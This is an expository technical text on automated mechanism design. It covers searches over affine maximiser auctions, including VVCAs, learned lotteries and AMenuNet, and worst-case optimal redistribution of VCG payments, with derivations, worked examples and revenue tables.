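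In 2003, Sandholm listed the choice of grid for continuous types as an open question and asked whether a designer could avoid grids altogether. One response is to search a parameterised class of mechanisms instead. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a person must first devise a good class, and that this has worked only in some domains.

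## Affine maximiser auctions: searching over weights and bonuses

An affine maximiser auction is a VCG mechanism with a positive weight for each bidder and a bonus, which may be negative, for each outcome. The auction is strategyproof and individually rational whatever the weights and bonuses are, so a program can search for the ones that earn the most revenue without truthfulness constraints or a grid of types. The economist Kevin Roberts studied these mechanisms in 1979, and Likhodedov and Sandholm began searching them for high-revenue auctions in *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004).

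### The rule and its two guarantees

Let $w_i > 0$ be the weight of bidder $i$ and $\lambda(a)$ the bonus of outcome $a$. The auction gives each outcome a score and chooses the outcome with the highest one:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \Big[\sum_i w_i v_i(a) + \lambda(a)\Big].$$

Each bidder pays the loss in score that its presence causes the others, divided by its own weight:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\max_a\Big(\sum_{j\ne i} w_j v_j(a) + \lambda(a)\Big) - \Big(\sum_{j\ne i} w_j v_j(a^*) + \lambda(a^*)\Big)\Big].$$

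With all weights equal to 1 and all bonuses equal to zero, this is the VCG mechanism.

The proof of strategyproofness follows the one for VCG. Write $M_{-i}$ for the first maximum in the payment, which does not depend on bidder $i$'s report. If the auction chooses outcome $a$ after some report by bidder $i$, that bidder's utility is

$$v_i(a) - p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\sum_{j} w_j v_j(a) + \lambda(a)\Big] - \frac{M_{-i}}{w_i}.$$

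The bracket is the score of outcome $a$ computed with bidder $i$'s true value. If bidder $i$ reports truthfully, the auction chooses the outcome that maximises this score, so the bidder cannot do better by lying.

If no bidder has a negative value for any outcome, a truthful bidder never loses by taking part. Let $M$ be the highest score with everyone included, so that bidder $i$'s utility is $(M - M_{-i})/w_i$. Adding bidder $i$'s term cannot lower any score, so $M \ge M_{-i}$ and this utility is never negative.

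Both arguments require the seller to fix the weights and bonuses before she sees the bids. She may base them on past data or public facts about the bidders, but a bonus that depended on a bidder's own report would give that bidder a reason to lie.

### One item and Myerson's auction

Suppose one item is for sale and the two bidders' values are uniform on $[0,1]$ and $[0,2]$. Their virtual values are $2v_1 - 1$ and $2v_2 - 2$. Myerson's auction sells to the bidder with the higher virtual value, or to nobody if both are negative. An affine maximiser does the same with weights $w_1 = w_2 = 2$ and bonuses of $-1$ for selling to bidder 1, $-2$ for selling to bidder 2 and $0$ for keeping the item. If the values are 0.9 and 1.3, the virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6. Bidder 1 wins and pays $\tfrac12(0.6 + 1) = 0.8$, the lowest bid that would still have won.

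The example also shows what each kind of parameter contributes. VCG, which is the second-price auction here, earns $5/12$, or about 0.417. Suppose the seller uses no bonuses but multiplies the weaker bidder's value by a weight $w$ between 1 and 2. Expected revenue is then

$$\frac{7w}{12} - \frac{w^2}{6},$$

which is largest at $w = 7/4$, where it is about 0.510. The weight makes the stronger bidder pay more when it wins, but it cannot stop a sale at a very low price. With the bonuses above, the auction earns $31/48$, or about 0.646. This is what Myerson's auction earns, so no auction can earn more.

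Myerson's auction fits in the class here because uniform values have virtual values that are straight lines in $v$. It also fits whenever the bidders share one regular distribution, since only the reserve price then remains to be set. It generally does not fit when the bidders' distributions differ and their virtual values are curved. For example, if the second bidder's value has density $2v$ on $[0,1]$, its virtual value is $\tfrac32 v - \tfrac{1}{2v}$. On a plot of the two bidders' values, the border between selling to one and selling to the other is a curve in Myerson's auction, but it has to be a straight line in an affine maximiser with these outcomes. Irregular distributions cause a similar difficulty, because Myerson's auction then treats a whole range of bids as equal.

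### Likhodedov and Sandholm's subclass

With several items, no known formula gave the parameters. Likhodedov and Sandholm started from two reasons why VCG earns less than it might. One is that it does not capture the gains from bundling. Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B at 9 and 2, bidder 2 values them at 3 and 8, and both are additive, meaning that they value the pair at the sum. VCG sells A for 3 and B for 2. Both bidders value the pair at 11, so selling it in a second-price auction would bring in 11. An affine maximiser can achieve the same effect with a large enough bonus for outcomes that give both items to one bidder.

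The other reason is that VCG does not handicap strong bidders. If one bidder's value for an item lies between 2 and 3 and the others' values lie between 0 and 1, VCG never charges more than 1. A bonus of $-2$ for selling to the strong bidder and of $-1$ for selling to anyone else raises the price to 2, and the item still always sells. The seller needs to know the value distributions to set such bonuses. Likhodedov and Sandholm proved that no deterministic strategyproof auction designed without this knowledge can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal revenue.

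An affine maximiser has a separate bonus for each way of allocating the items. For $n$ bidders and $m$ items there are $(n+1)^m$ allocations if the seller may keep items, which is more than a million for three bidders and ten items. Likhodedov and Sandholm therefore defined a subclass, virtual valuations combinatorial auctions (VVCAs), in which the bonus of an allocation is a sum with one term per bidder:

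$$\lambda(a) = \sum_i \lambda_i(a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the set of items that bidder $i$ receives. This leaves $n \cdot 2^m$ bonuses, or 3,072 in the same example. The expression $w_i v_i(a_i) + \lambda_i(a_i)$ plays the part of Myerson's virtual value. The seller can also set a reserve price $r$ for a particular bidder and set of items by making that bonus equal to $-w_i r$.

The weight cannot also vary with the set of items, even though a bidder can be strong for one set and weak for another, because the auction would no longer be strategyproof. Suppose a single bidder can receive either A or B, and the auction doubles the bidder's value for A, so the bidder gets A whenever $2v(A) > v(B)$. In a strategyproof auction, the bidder must in effect face a price for each item, and prefers A when $v(A) - v(B)$ exceeds the price of A minus the price of B. No pair of prices makes these two rules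 agree for all values.

### Searching with samples

For a single set of bids, revenue jumps whenever a change of parameters changes the winning allocation. But Likhodedov and Sandholm proved that when the values have continuous densities, expected revenue is continuous in the parameters and differentiable almost everywhere. They estimated expected revenue by drawing valuations from the distribution, running the auction on each draw and averaging the payments. They then used hill climbing to change the parameters step by step and raise this estimate. Later researchers bounded the generalisation error of this kind of search.

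The revenue surface has more than one local maximum, so hill climbing can stop at a poor one. For small auctions, Likhodedov and Sandholm started a climb from every point of a fine grid of parameters. For larger auctions, they proposed starting from VCG so that the search would at least improve on it. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide which of two values of a single bonus earns more, even given the bidders' valuations. A designer therefore has no fast, general way to rule out some bonuses in advance.

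Their experiments had two bidders and two items, and each estimate used 100,000 sampled valuations. In the last two settings, each bidder's value for the pair was the sum of its values for the two items plus a random amount between $-1$ and 1.

| Values for single items | VCG | Best VVCA found | Best affine maximiser found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bidders uniform on [0,1], additive | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
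| Both uniform on [1,2], pair worth more or less than the sum | 2.45 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| One uniform on [1,2], the other on [1,5], pair as above | 2.85 | 4.20 | 4.21 |

The differences between the last two columns are within the sampling error, so using the smaller class reduced revenue little, if at all, here. The gain over VCG is largest when the bidders differ, as the one-item example suggested. However, VCG is a weak baseline for the additive setting. Two separate Myerson auctions earn 0.833 there, so reserve prices alone account for most of the improvement.

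Sandholm and Likhodedov extended this work in *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* (2015). They constructed VVCAs that come within a logarithmic factor of the optimal revenue in two special settings, including the sale of a limited supply to additive bidders. For general valuations they used economic insights to decide which parameters to search first. In the settings they tested, their auctions had the highest revenues then known for deterministic mechanisms.

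In the additive setting with values uniform on $[0,1]$, these searches reached revenues of 0.860 with a VVCA and 0.862 with affine maximisers that treat the two bidders alike. Both figures are lower than those of 2004 but within the earlier margin of error of about ±0.02. Restricting the search to symmetric auctions worked poorly when the bidders differed. When the second bidder's values ran up to 5, the symmetric auctions earned 3.748, compared with 4.209 for the VVCA.

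The searches did not find the best auction in the class. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Mixed-Bundling Auctions with Reserve Prices*, had studied a much smaller family of two-item auctions. The seller enters reserve values for each set of items, and a fictitious participant adds a bonus whenever both items go to the same bidder. Revenue in this family has an explicit formula, and the best parameters earn 0.871 in the uniform setting. Every auction in the family is also a VVCA, so the best VVCA must earn at least 0.871, and the search that reached 0.860 stopped too early.

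The auction that Okada and Mikami proved optimal among those that always sell both items is also an affine maximiser, with equal weights and a single bonus of 1/3.

### Better gradients for deterministic auctions

Later researchers used gradients instead of step-by-step hill climbing. In *Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that deterministic auctions deserve more attention because they are easier to explain and run, which is why online advertising uses them. They point out that earlier gradient searches over VVCAs wrongly treated the winning allocation as fixed, ignoring how the parameters affect who wins.

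Suppose, for example, that there is one buyer, whose value is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the price is $r$. The buyer accepts with probability $1 - r$, so expected revenue is $r(1 - r)$ and changes with the price at the rate $1 - 2r$. A search that ignored the fall in the probability of acceptance would use the rate $1 - r$ instead. That rate is positive for every price below 1, so the search would raise the price towards 1, where the probability of a sale is zero.

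Duan and colleagues separate the two effects by rewriting revenue as

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i v_i(a^*) - \sum_i \frac{M - M_{-i}}{w_i}.$$

The first sum is the bidders' total value for the outcome, and the second is the utility they keep. The utility changes continuously with the parameters, so ordinary gradients work for it. The total value is constant until the winning allocation changes, when it jumps. To estimate its slope, the method repeatedly adds small random amounts to all the weights and bonuses and measures how the average total value responds.

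Computing the winner of a VVCA is NP-hard. Duan and colleagues solve it by adding one bidder at a time and storing the best score for every set of items allocated so far. The running time grows as $n \cdot 3^m$, because each item can go to the new bidder, go to an earlier bidder or remain unallocated. This is still exponential in the number of items, but a graphics processor can handle many valuation profiles at once. The resulting auctions earned more than other deterministic ones. In large auctions with dissimilar bidders, they also earned more than affine maximisers that may use lotteries.

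### Why Roberts' theorem does not settle the matter

A designer might justify searching only affine maximisers by citing Roberts' theorem. It states that if there are at least three possible outcomes and every participant could have any value for any outcome, then every strategyproof mechanism is an affine maximiser. Under those conditions, the restriction would exclude no strategyproof mechanisms.

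Ordinary auctions do not meet the conditions. Curry and colleagues explain in their 2025 survey that bidders would need to have possibly unlimited positive or negative values for the items they and their opponents receive. For example, a bidder might pay a fortune to keep a painting away from a rival, or to make sure the rival got it. An ordinary bidder cares only about its own items, values receiving nothing at zero and is never worse off with an extra item. These restrictions rule out many possible lies, so more mechanisms are strategyproof.

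A strategyproof auction with three or more outcomes need not be an affine maximiser. Myerson's auction of one item to two bidders has three outcomes and is strategyproof, but it is not an affine maximiser when the bidders are dissimilar and their virtual values are curved. Running such an auction separately for each item gives a counterexample with several items and additive bidders.

Likhodedov and Sandholm relied on a different theorem, which Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan proved in 2003 for auctions where bidders may value sets of items in arbitrary ways. Under some further conditions, every strategyproof auction of this kind is "almost" an affine maximiser: it follows the affine rule once valuations are high enough. This is better evidence for the class because it concerns auctions. But the theorem does not cover additive bidders, the usual test case, and it allows other rules at low valuations,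 where reserve prices have much of their effect. Likhodedov and Sandholm acknowledged that other auctions can be truthful for particular kinds of valuations.

### Learning which lotteries to offer

The proof of strategyproofness works for any fixed list of outcomes, and the list may include lotteries. In *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022) made the list part of the search. Each entry has a bonus and a table giving the probability that each bidder receives each item. The program starts with 2,048 or 4,096 random entries and adjusts the probabilities, the bonuses and, where bidders differ, the weights.

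The choice of the highest-scoring entry changes abruptly and has no useful gradient, so during training the program replaces it with a softmax, an average over all entries that gives more weight to higher scores. After training, the auction goes back to the exact rule, so poor training can reduce revenue but cannot break either guarantee.

Lotteries greatly increased revenue on a distribution chosen to favour them, with four items and two bidders who each want only one item. Valuations were drawn from five specially constructed points. Over eight random starts, auctions with lotteries earned 2.06 on average, while deterministic affine maximisers earned 0.84. The worst run with lotteries earned 1.87, and the best deterministic run earned 1.46.

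In the standard setting of two additive bidders and two items uniform on $[0,1]$, lotteries made no difference. The best learned auction earned 0.868 and used only deterministic outcomes. This is more than 0.862 but less than the 0.871 that Tang and Sandholm's family reaches. RegretNet earned 0.878, but with a small amount of regret.

With three bidders and ten items, the learned auction earned 5.345, compared with 5.31 for separate Myerson auctions and 5.541 for RegretNet. With five bidders and ten items, several attempts failed to beat the separate auctions.

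The trained auctions are easy to describe. In the two-item setting, only seven to ten of the 4,096 entries were chosen across 100,000 sampled auctions. A seller could print those entries and their bonuses on a page, but couldn't do the same for RegretNet.

The unused entries do nothing in the final auction, but the search needed them. Curry and colleagues retrained the two-item auction using only the entries that had survived, reset to their original random values, and it earned 0.870 on average. When trained with the same number of fresh random entries, it earned only 0.772. A long list seems to help because it is more likely to contain a few good starting points.

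### AMenuNet

Another drawback of learning every entry directly is that a new set of bidders or items requires new training. Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, trained a neural network, AMenuNet, to produce the entries, weights and bonuses. Its inputs are public descriptions of the bidders and items, or just their identities. It uses attention layers, the main component of language models, so that the representation of each bidder and item depends on the others. The auction uses the bids only afterwards, when it applies the affine maximiser rule to the network's output, so it remains exactly strategyproof.

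In these comparisons, all bidders are additive and their values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. The column for learned lotteries gives results for the method of Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson.

| Bidders and items | VCG | Separate Myerson auctions | Learned lotteries | AMenuNet | RegretNet (regret below 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 1.665 | 2.076 | 2.235 | 2.277 | 2.339 |
| 3 and 10 | 5.000 | 5.314 | 5.345 | 5.590 | 5.541 |
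| 5 and 5 | 3.332 | 3.357 | 2.853 | 3.392 | 3.426 |

AMenuNet earned the most among the strategyproof auctions in every row. Its advantage over separate Myerson auctions was about 10 percent with two bidders and only 1 percent with five. With more bidders, competition already drives up the price of each item, and there is less to gain from bundling. In the last row, the direct search earned 2.853, which is less than VCG earned. VCG is itself an affine maximiser, so the search failed there.

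With two bidders and three items, AMenuNet earned 1.311, slightly more than RegretNet's 1.291, even though RegretNet can represent a wider range of rules.

Duan and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them. In a setting with five bidders, two items and public descriptions, revenue was 0.755 with the full network. Fixing all weights at 1 reduced it to 0.701, and fixing all bonuses at zero reduced it to 0.336. Replacing the learned entries with the full list of deterministic allocations lowered it by only 0.008, but for ten items that list is too long to use. In the auction with two bidders and five items, the network learned to give the empty allocation a large bonus. The seller then keeps everything when all bids are low, as she would with a reserve price.

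Tests on problems whose optimal auction is known show how much revenue is lost in training. For one item and three bidders whose values follow the same exponential distribution, the optimal auction is Myerson's, which is an affine maximiser and earns 2.749. AMenuNet earned 2.738. For a single buyer and two items with values uniform on $[4,7]$ and $[4,16]$, the optimal auction is a finite menu that earns 9.781. With one bidder, an affine maximiser can reproduce any finite menu if its list is long enough. AMenuNet earned 9.622. Since an affine maximiser can earn the optimal revenue in both cases, the shortfalls of 0.4 and 1.6 percent come from the search.

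Affine maximisers are especially convenient when there are few possible outcomes, because a program can compare them all directly. *DiffAuction* (2026) applies them to advertising in generated images, where several advertisers can share a single picture. The platform prepares a short, public list of configurations, each specifying how large a share every advertiser should have. A learned affine maximiser then chooses one configuration and computes the payments.

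### Revenue the class cannot reach

Even a perfect search over affine maximisers may miss the best strategyproof auction. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson expected that better auctions exist outside the class in most settings, and thought this was probably why RegretNet earned more than their method. That comparison is inconclusive because RegretNet is only approximately strategyproof. GemNet, a later network, allows a cleaner comparison because it is exactly strategyproof and not limited to affine maximisers. It earns more than the affine maximiser methods in the standard uniform settings, and Jiang and colleagues certified that its revenue there is close to the optimum.

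The loss can be much larger when bidders' values are correlated. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one item and two bidders whose values are uniform on $[0,1]$ and always add up to 1. The seller can infer each bidder's value from the other's report, so she can offer the item to the bidder with the higher value at a price of 1 minus the other's report, which equals the winner's value. She earns $3/4$ on average, and the auction is strategyproof because no bidder's report affects its own price.

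An affine maximiser cannot do this, because the price it charges a winner never falls when another bidder's value rises, and here it would need to. Among deterministic affine maximisers that treat the two bidders alike, the best has a reserve price of 1/2 and earns 1/2.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best deterministic affine maximiser can earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimum. In their example, bidder 1's value lies between a small number $\epsilon$ and 1, with a density proportional to $1/v^2$. Any fixed price then earns at most $\epsilon$, because the lower chance of a sale offsets any increase in price. The other bidders' values are tiny and fall linearly as bidder 1's value rises, so they reveal it exactly. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, bidder 1's value averages about 0.047, and a seller who could use the others' reports would collect all of it. Lotteries do not fully close the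 gap, however long the list is.

Their remedy is to add to each bidder's payment an extra charge that depends only on the other bidders' reports. A bidder cannot influence this charge, so the auction remains strategyproof. In the example where the values add up to 1, suppose bidder 2 reports 0.3. Bidder 1's value must then be 0.7, and the second-price auction would leave it with a utility of 0.4. An extra charge of 0.4 raises its payment to 0.7.

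The charge can break individual rationality, because a bidder whose value is lower than predicted from the others' reports may end up with a loss. Sun and colleagues penalise such losses during training and then let any bidder with negative utility withdraw, receiving and paying nothing. The bidder's utility becomes the larger of zero and what it was before, so a report that was best before is still best, and the final auction is both strategyproof and individually rational.

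Sun and colleagues tested the method on values that were strongly but not perfectly correlated, with the bidders sharing a random total value for each item. With two bidders and five items, AMenuNet earned 1.88 and the auction with extra charges earned 2.27 after withdrawals. With five bidders, five items and weaker correlation, they earned 1.024 and 1.033. Sun and colleagues also proved that for a single item and bidders with independent values, the extra charge cannot raise the revenue of the best deterministic affine maximiser.

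## Returning auction payments to the bidders: linear redistribution rules

Some auctions have no seller. Partners who can no longer work together may auction their company among themselves, and colleagues who share a powerful computer may auction a day's use of it. The VCG mechanism gives the item to whoever values it most, but its payments leave the group, and the bidders would be better off if they got the money back. They cannot always get all of it, because the Green-Laffont theorem shows that no strategyproof mechanism that always picks the outcome of greatest total value can also make the payments sum to zero every time. In *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, Guo and Conitzer (2009) used a linear program to find the rule in a small class that guarantees to return the most, then proved that no rule outside the class can guarantee more.

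### Rebates that keep the auction strategyproof

In the earlier second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the first bidder wins and pays 7. If each bidder then received a third of the payment, the second bidder could raise its bid to 9. It would still lose, but its share would rise from 7/3 to 3.

A rebate that depends only on the other bidders' reports avoids this problem, because a bidder cannot change it by lying. If rebates are never negative, the mechanism also remains individually rational. The designer must also ensure that the rebates never add up to more than the payments, since nobody else would cover a deficit.

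Bailey and Cavallo had each proposed a rebate of this kind. For a single item and $n$ bidders, both proposals give each bidder $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the others. In the example, the first two bidders receive 4/3 each and the third receives 7/3, so the group recovers 5 of the 7. The second-highest bid among a bidder's rivals can never exceed the price, so there is never a deficit. If the third bidder had bid zero, the group would have recovered only 7/3.

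All of these rules need a fixed, known set of bidders. If anyone could join, people with no interest in the item would do so to collect a rebate.

### A small linear program

Now let there be $m$ identical units and $n$ bidders who each want one, with values $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_n$. VCG gives the units to the top $m$ bidders at a price of $v_{m+1}$ each and collects $m v_{m+1}$. In Guo and Conitzer's class, a bidder whose rivals bid $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge \dots \ge x_{n-1}$ receives

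$$r = c_0 + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots + c_{n-1} x_{n-1}.$$

The Bailey-Cavallo rebate is the member of this family with $c_{m+1} = m/n$ and all other coefficients zero. Every choice of coefficients gives a strategyproof mechanism, but some of these mechanisms run a deficit or leave a bidder worse off than not taking part. Among the rest, the designer wants the one with the largest $k$, where $k$ is the share of the payments that the rebates are guaranteed to return for every possible set of bids.

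That is an infinite number of constraints. Guo (2010), in *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design*, reduces them to a few. A linear expression in decreasing, nonnegative bids is never negative if and only if it is nonnegative whenever the highest few bids are 1 and the rest are 0. The program therefore needs to check only bids of this form.

Take four bidders and one unit. Let $t_j$ be a bidder's rebate when $j$ of its rivals bid 1 and the others bid 0, so that $t_j = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_j$. If at most one bidder bids 1, the price is zero and there is nothing to return, which forces $t_0 = t_1 = 0$. If two bid 1, the price is 1. Each of those two has one rival bidding 1 and receives $t_1 = 0$, while the other two bidders receive $t_2$ each. If three bid 1, they receive $t_2$ each and the fourth receives $t_3$. If all four bid 1, everyone receives $t_3$. The problem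 is then to maximise $k$ subject to $t_2, t_3 \ge 0$ and

$$k \le 2t_2 \le 1, \qquad k \le 3t_2 + t_3 \le 1, \qquad k \le 4t_3 \le 1.$$

The first condition requires $t_2 \ge k/2$ and the last requires $t_3 \ge k/4$, so $3t_2 + t_3$ is at least $7k/4$. This sum cannot exceed 1, so $k$ is at most $4/7$. The values $t_2 = 2/7$ and $t_3 = 1/7$ reach this limit. With these values, each bidder receives 2/7 of the second-highest bid among its rivals, minus 1/7 of the third-highest.

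With ten bidders and one unit, the program has 9 unknowns and 26 inequalities. The full linear program over tables of types would need ten billion rows to cover just ten possible values per bidder, whereas the rebate rule is valid for all real bids.

### How much the best rule returns

Guo and Conitzer first solved the program numerically and then found a general solution. The best guaranteed share is

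$$k^* = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{j}},$$

and the coefficients for $i = m+1, \dots, n-1$ are

$$c_i^* = \frac{(-1)^{i+m-1}(n-m)\binom{n-1}{m-1}}{i\,\binom{n-1}{i}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{j}}{\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{j}}.$$

The other coefficients are zero. For five bidders and one unit, the formula gives $11/45$, $-1/9$ and $1/15$. The signs alternate, and adding up all the rebates shows why. The money left over is

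$$(1-k^*)\,m\,\big(v_{m+1} - v_{m+2} + v_{m+3} - \dots \pm v_n\big).$$

Because the bids are in decreasing order, the bracket lies between zero and $v_{m+1}$. The mechanism therefore never runs a deficit and never keeps more than a share $1-k^*$ of the payments.

For one unit, $k^*$ simplifies to $1 - (n-1)/(2^{n-1}-1)$. The table compares the rule with the Bailey-Cavallo rebate. The last two columns give the average money lost when values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$.

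| Bidders | Guaranteed share, best rule | Guaranteed share, Bailey-Cavallo | Average loss, best rule | Average loss, Bailey-Cavallo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 57.1% | 50.0% | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 0.089 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 90.5% | 71.4% | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 98.2% | 80.0% | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 99.996% | 90.0% | 0.00002 | 0.005 |

With many bidders, each extra bidder roughly halves the largest share of the payments that the best rule can fail to return. For the Bailey-Cavallo rebate, that share is $2/n$, which shrinks much more slowly.

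The rule that is best in the worst case returns more than Bailey-Cavallo for some sets of bids and less for others. With four bids of 10, 7, 0 and 0, it returns 4 of the 7 collected, while Bailey-Cavallo returns 3.5. With bids of 10, 7, 4 and 1, it returns about 5.29, while Bailey-Cavallo returns 5.5. When values are uniformly distributed and there are four to six bidders, Bailey-Cavallo loses less money on average than the worst-case rule. A group that knows its members' likely values may prefer a rule that maximises the expected rebate, and Guo and Conitzer also derived the best linear rule for that purpose.

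The guaranteed share also falls as units become less scarce. With ten bidders, it is 92.8 percent for two units, 67.0 percent for four, 10 percent for eight and zero for nine. In such cases a group can do better by destroying units. Suppose three bidders each value a unit at 1. If VCG allocates two units, the winners pay 1 each, no redistribution rule can guarantee to return any of the money, and the group's total utility is zero. If the group commits beforehand to destroying one unit, the single winner pays 1, each bidder receives a rebate of 1/3, and total utility is 1. Guo used the same kind of optimisation to design mechanisms that destroy units or divide the bidders and units into separate groups.

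### Why no other rule can guarantee more

Searching only linear rebates cannot show whether a nonlinear one would do better, but Guo and Conitzer proved that none does in any deterministic mechanism that treats the bidders alike, is strategyproof, gives the units to the bidders who value them most and never runs a deficit.

The case of four bidders shows how the proof works. In any such mechanism, a bidder's rebate is some function of its rivals' bids. Let $t_j$ be the rebate when $j$ of the three rivals bid 1 and the rest bid 0. If everyone bids 0, the four rebates of $t_0$ must sum to zero, so $t_0 = 0$. If one bidder bids 1, the payments are still zero, so $t_0 + 3t_1 = 0$ and $t_1 = 0$. The remaining cases give exactly the inequalities of the linear program, which limit $k$ to $4/7$. This proof does not require the function to be linear or the mechanism to be individually rational, so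 giving up individual rationality would not allow a larger $k$.

The economist Hervé Moulin independently found the same mechanism. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) explains that Moulin minimised the money lost relative to the total value of the allocation, whereas Guo and Conitzer minimised it relative to the VCG payments. Dropping individual rationality, the requirement that no bidder loses by taking part, changes Moulin's optimum when there are several units, but does not change Guo and Conitzer's.

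The result extends, with the same guaranteed share, to bidders who want several units, provided each further unit is worth no more to them than the one before. If later units can be worth more than earlier ones and there are at least two units, no redistribution rule can guarantee more than plain VCG, which returns nothing.

### Choosing a subfamily, and a case without money

Guo and Conitzer (2010), in *Computationally Feasible Automated Mechanism Design*, made this approach into a general method. The designer chooses a subfamily of mechanisms with a few parameters, optimises within it, then works out how much better a mechanism outside it could be. Choosing the subfamily is the difficult step, because one broad enough to contain good mechanisms may be too hard to search. Guo admits that relying so much on human expertise may be disappointing from an AI perspective, but argues that the method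 had contributed more to economic theory than fully automatic search.

The final step does not always show that the subfamily contains the optimum. *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors* (Guo and Conitzer, 2010) applies the approach to two people who must divide several items without money. The designer knows nothing about their likely preferences. Each person's values for the items add up to 1, and a person can receive a fraction of an item or a chance of getting it. The aim is to guarantee the largest possible share of the total value that a planner who knew both people's values could achieve. Splitting every item evenly guarantees half of that value.

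In this class of mechanisms, a coin toss picks one person to receive one unit of artificial currency and buy parts of the items. The other person gets whatever is left. The price of each item rises as the buyer takes more of it. This is strategyproof because the buyer faces a fixed price schedule and the other person's report has no effect on the outcome.

Rising prices discourage a buyer from taking all of an item they only slightly prefer. Suppose the first person cares only about item A, and the second slightly prefers A to B. The planner would give A to the first person and B to the second, for a total value of about 1.5. If the first person chooses, the result is the same. If the second person chooses at a fixed price of 1 per item, they take all of A, and total value falls to about 0.5. If prices rise steeply enough, the second person buys nearly equal parts of A and B, and total value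 is about 1. Averaged over the coin toss, total value is 1.25 with rising prices and 1 with fixed prices.

When the price rises linearly with the amount already spent on the item, the class has a single parameter. For two items, the best mechanism that Guo and Conitzer found guarantees 82.8 percent of the planner's total. To bound what mechanisms outside the class could achieve, they solved a linear program over all strategyproof mechanisms for people whose values are multiples of 1/50. Its optimum was 84.1 percent. A mechanism for all values must also work for these, so no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more. The mechanism in the program's solution doesn't have to work for other values, because only the upper bound is needed.

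As the number of items grows, the share that any mechanism with rising prices can guarantee falls to at most one half, which is no better than splitting everything evenly.

### Finding the valid parameters by algebra

The designer of such a subfamily usually has to make sure that every member is a valid mechanism, or derive the constraints on the parameters by hand. *Parametric Mechanism Design via Quantifier Elimination* (Iwasaki, Fujita and colleagues, 2015) uses a program to derive these constraints. The method starts from a "skeleton", a rule with unknown parameters, which may be invalid for many parameter values.

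For one item and two bidders, a skeleton can offer each bidder a price that depends linearly on the other's report:

$$q_1 = a_1 + b_1 v_2, \qquad q_2 = a_2 + b_2 v_1.$$

A bidder wins and pays its price if its value is higher than that price. No bidder can affect its own price, so the rule is strategyproof for all parameters. But both bidders might win the single item, so the parameters are valid only if, for all $v_1$ and $v_2$, at least one bidder's value is no higher than its price.

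Quantifier elimination is a technique from computer algebra that turns a statement containing "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent condition on the parameters alone. For example, some real number $x$ satisfies $x^2 + ax + b \le c$ exactly when $a^2 - 4b + 4c \ge 0$. In the auction, suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and both bidders have the same $a$ and the same nonnegative $b$. The rule is valid exactly when $a \ge 0$ and $a + b \ge 1$. The second-price auction, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, is at the corner of this region. The designer can search the region for a good mechanism without dividing the values into a grid.

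Iwasaki and colleagues used the method for an auction in which the first bidder cannot pay more than a publicly known budget $w$, and the item must always be sold. They started from piecewise linear prices and obtained a class of rules with one parameter, $\lambda$. If either bidder's value is below $w$, the rule is the ordinary second-price auction. If both values are at least $w$, the first bidder wins and pays $w$ when the second bidder's value is below $\lambda$, and otherwise the second bidder wins and pays $\lambda$.

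They proved that the best $\lambda$ is the first bidder's average value, conditional on that value being at least $w$. Suppose the budget is 0.4 and the first bidder's value is uniform on $[0,1]$, so $\lambda$ is 0.7. If the second bidder's value is 0.6, the first bidder wins and pays 0.4, even if its own value is 0.5. Asking the first bidder whether its value is 0.5 or 0.9 would not help, because at any price within the budget, a bidder with either value would report whatever value won the item. The auction can therefore only compare the second bidder's value with an average. With this $\lambda$, the mechanism achieves the highest expected total value of any deterministic, strategyproof mechanism that always sells the item and never pays the bidders. As with the linear rebates, people wrote the optimality proof, and it covers mechanisms outside the class.

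### Where linear rebates fail

Linear rebates work well for identical units, but not when the objects differ and a bidder's values for them can be unrelated. *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2008) proves that no linear rebate can guarantee to return a positive share of the payments in this setting. Nonlinear rebates can guarantee a positive share.

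In *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms Through Neural Networks*, Manisha, Jawahar and Gujar (2018) trained networks on randomly generated bids to compute the rebates. For identical units, networks restricted to linear rebates matched the known optimal rules, both in the worst case and on average. A nonlinear network returned more on average than the best linear rule, so restricting rebates to linear rules in this setting reduces what bidders get back on average but not in the worst case.

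Strategyproofness is again automatic if the network computes each bidder's rebate without using that bidder's own bid. The no-deficit condition is harder to ensure, because it must hold for all bids and training covers only some of them. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* instead describes a system in which a language model writes the rebate rule as a short program and revises it over many rounds. Before scoring a rule, the system uses a separate step to repair it if it would run a deficit. The system rediscovered a redistribution rule that people had designed by hand.

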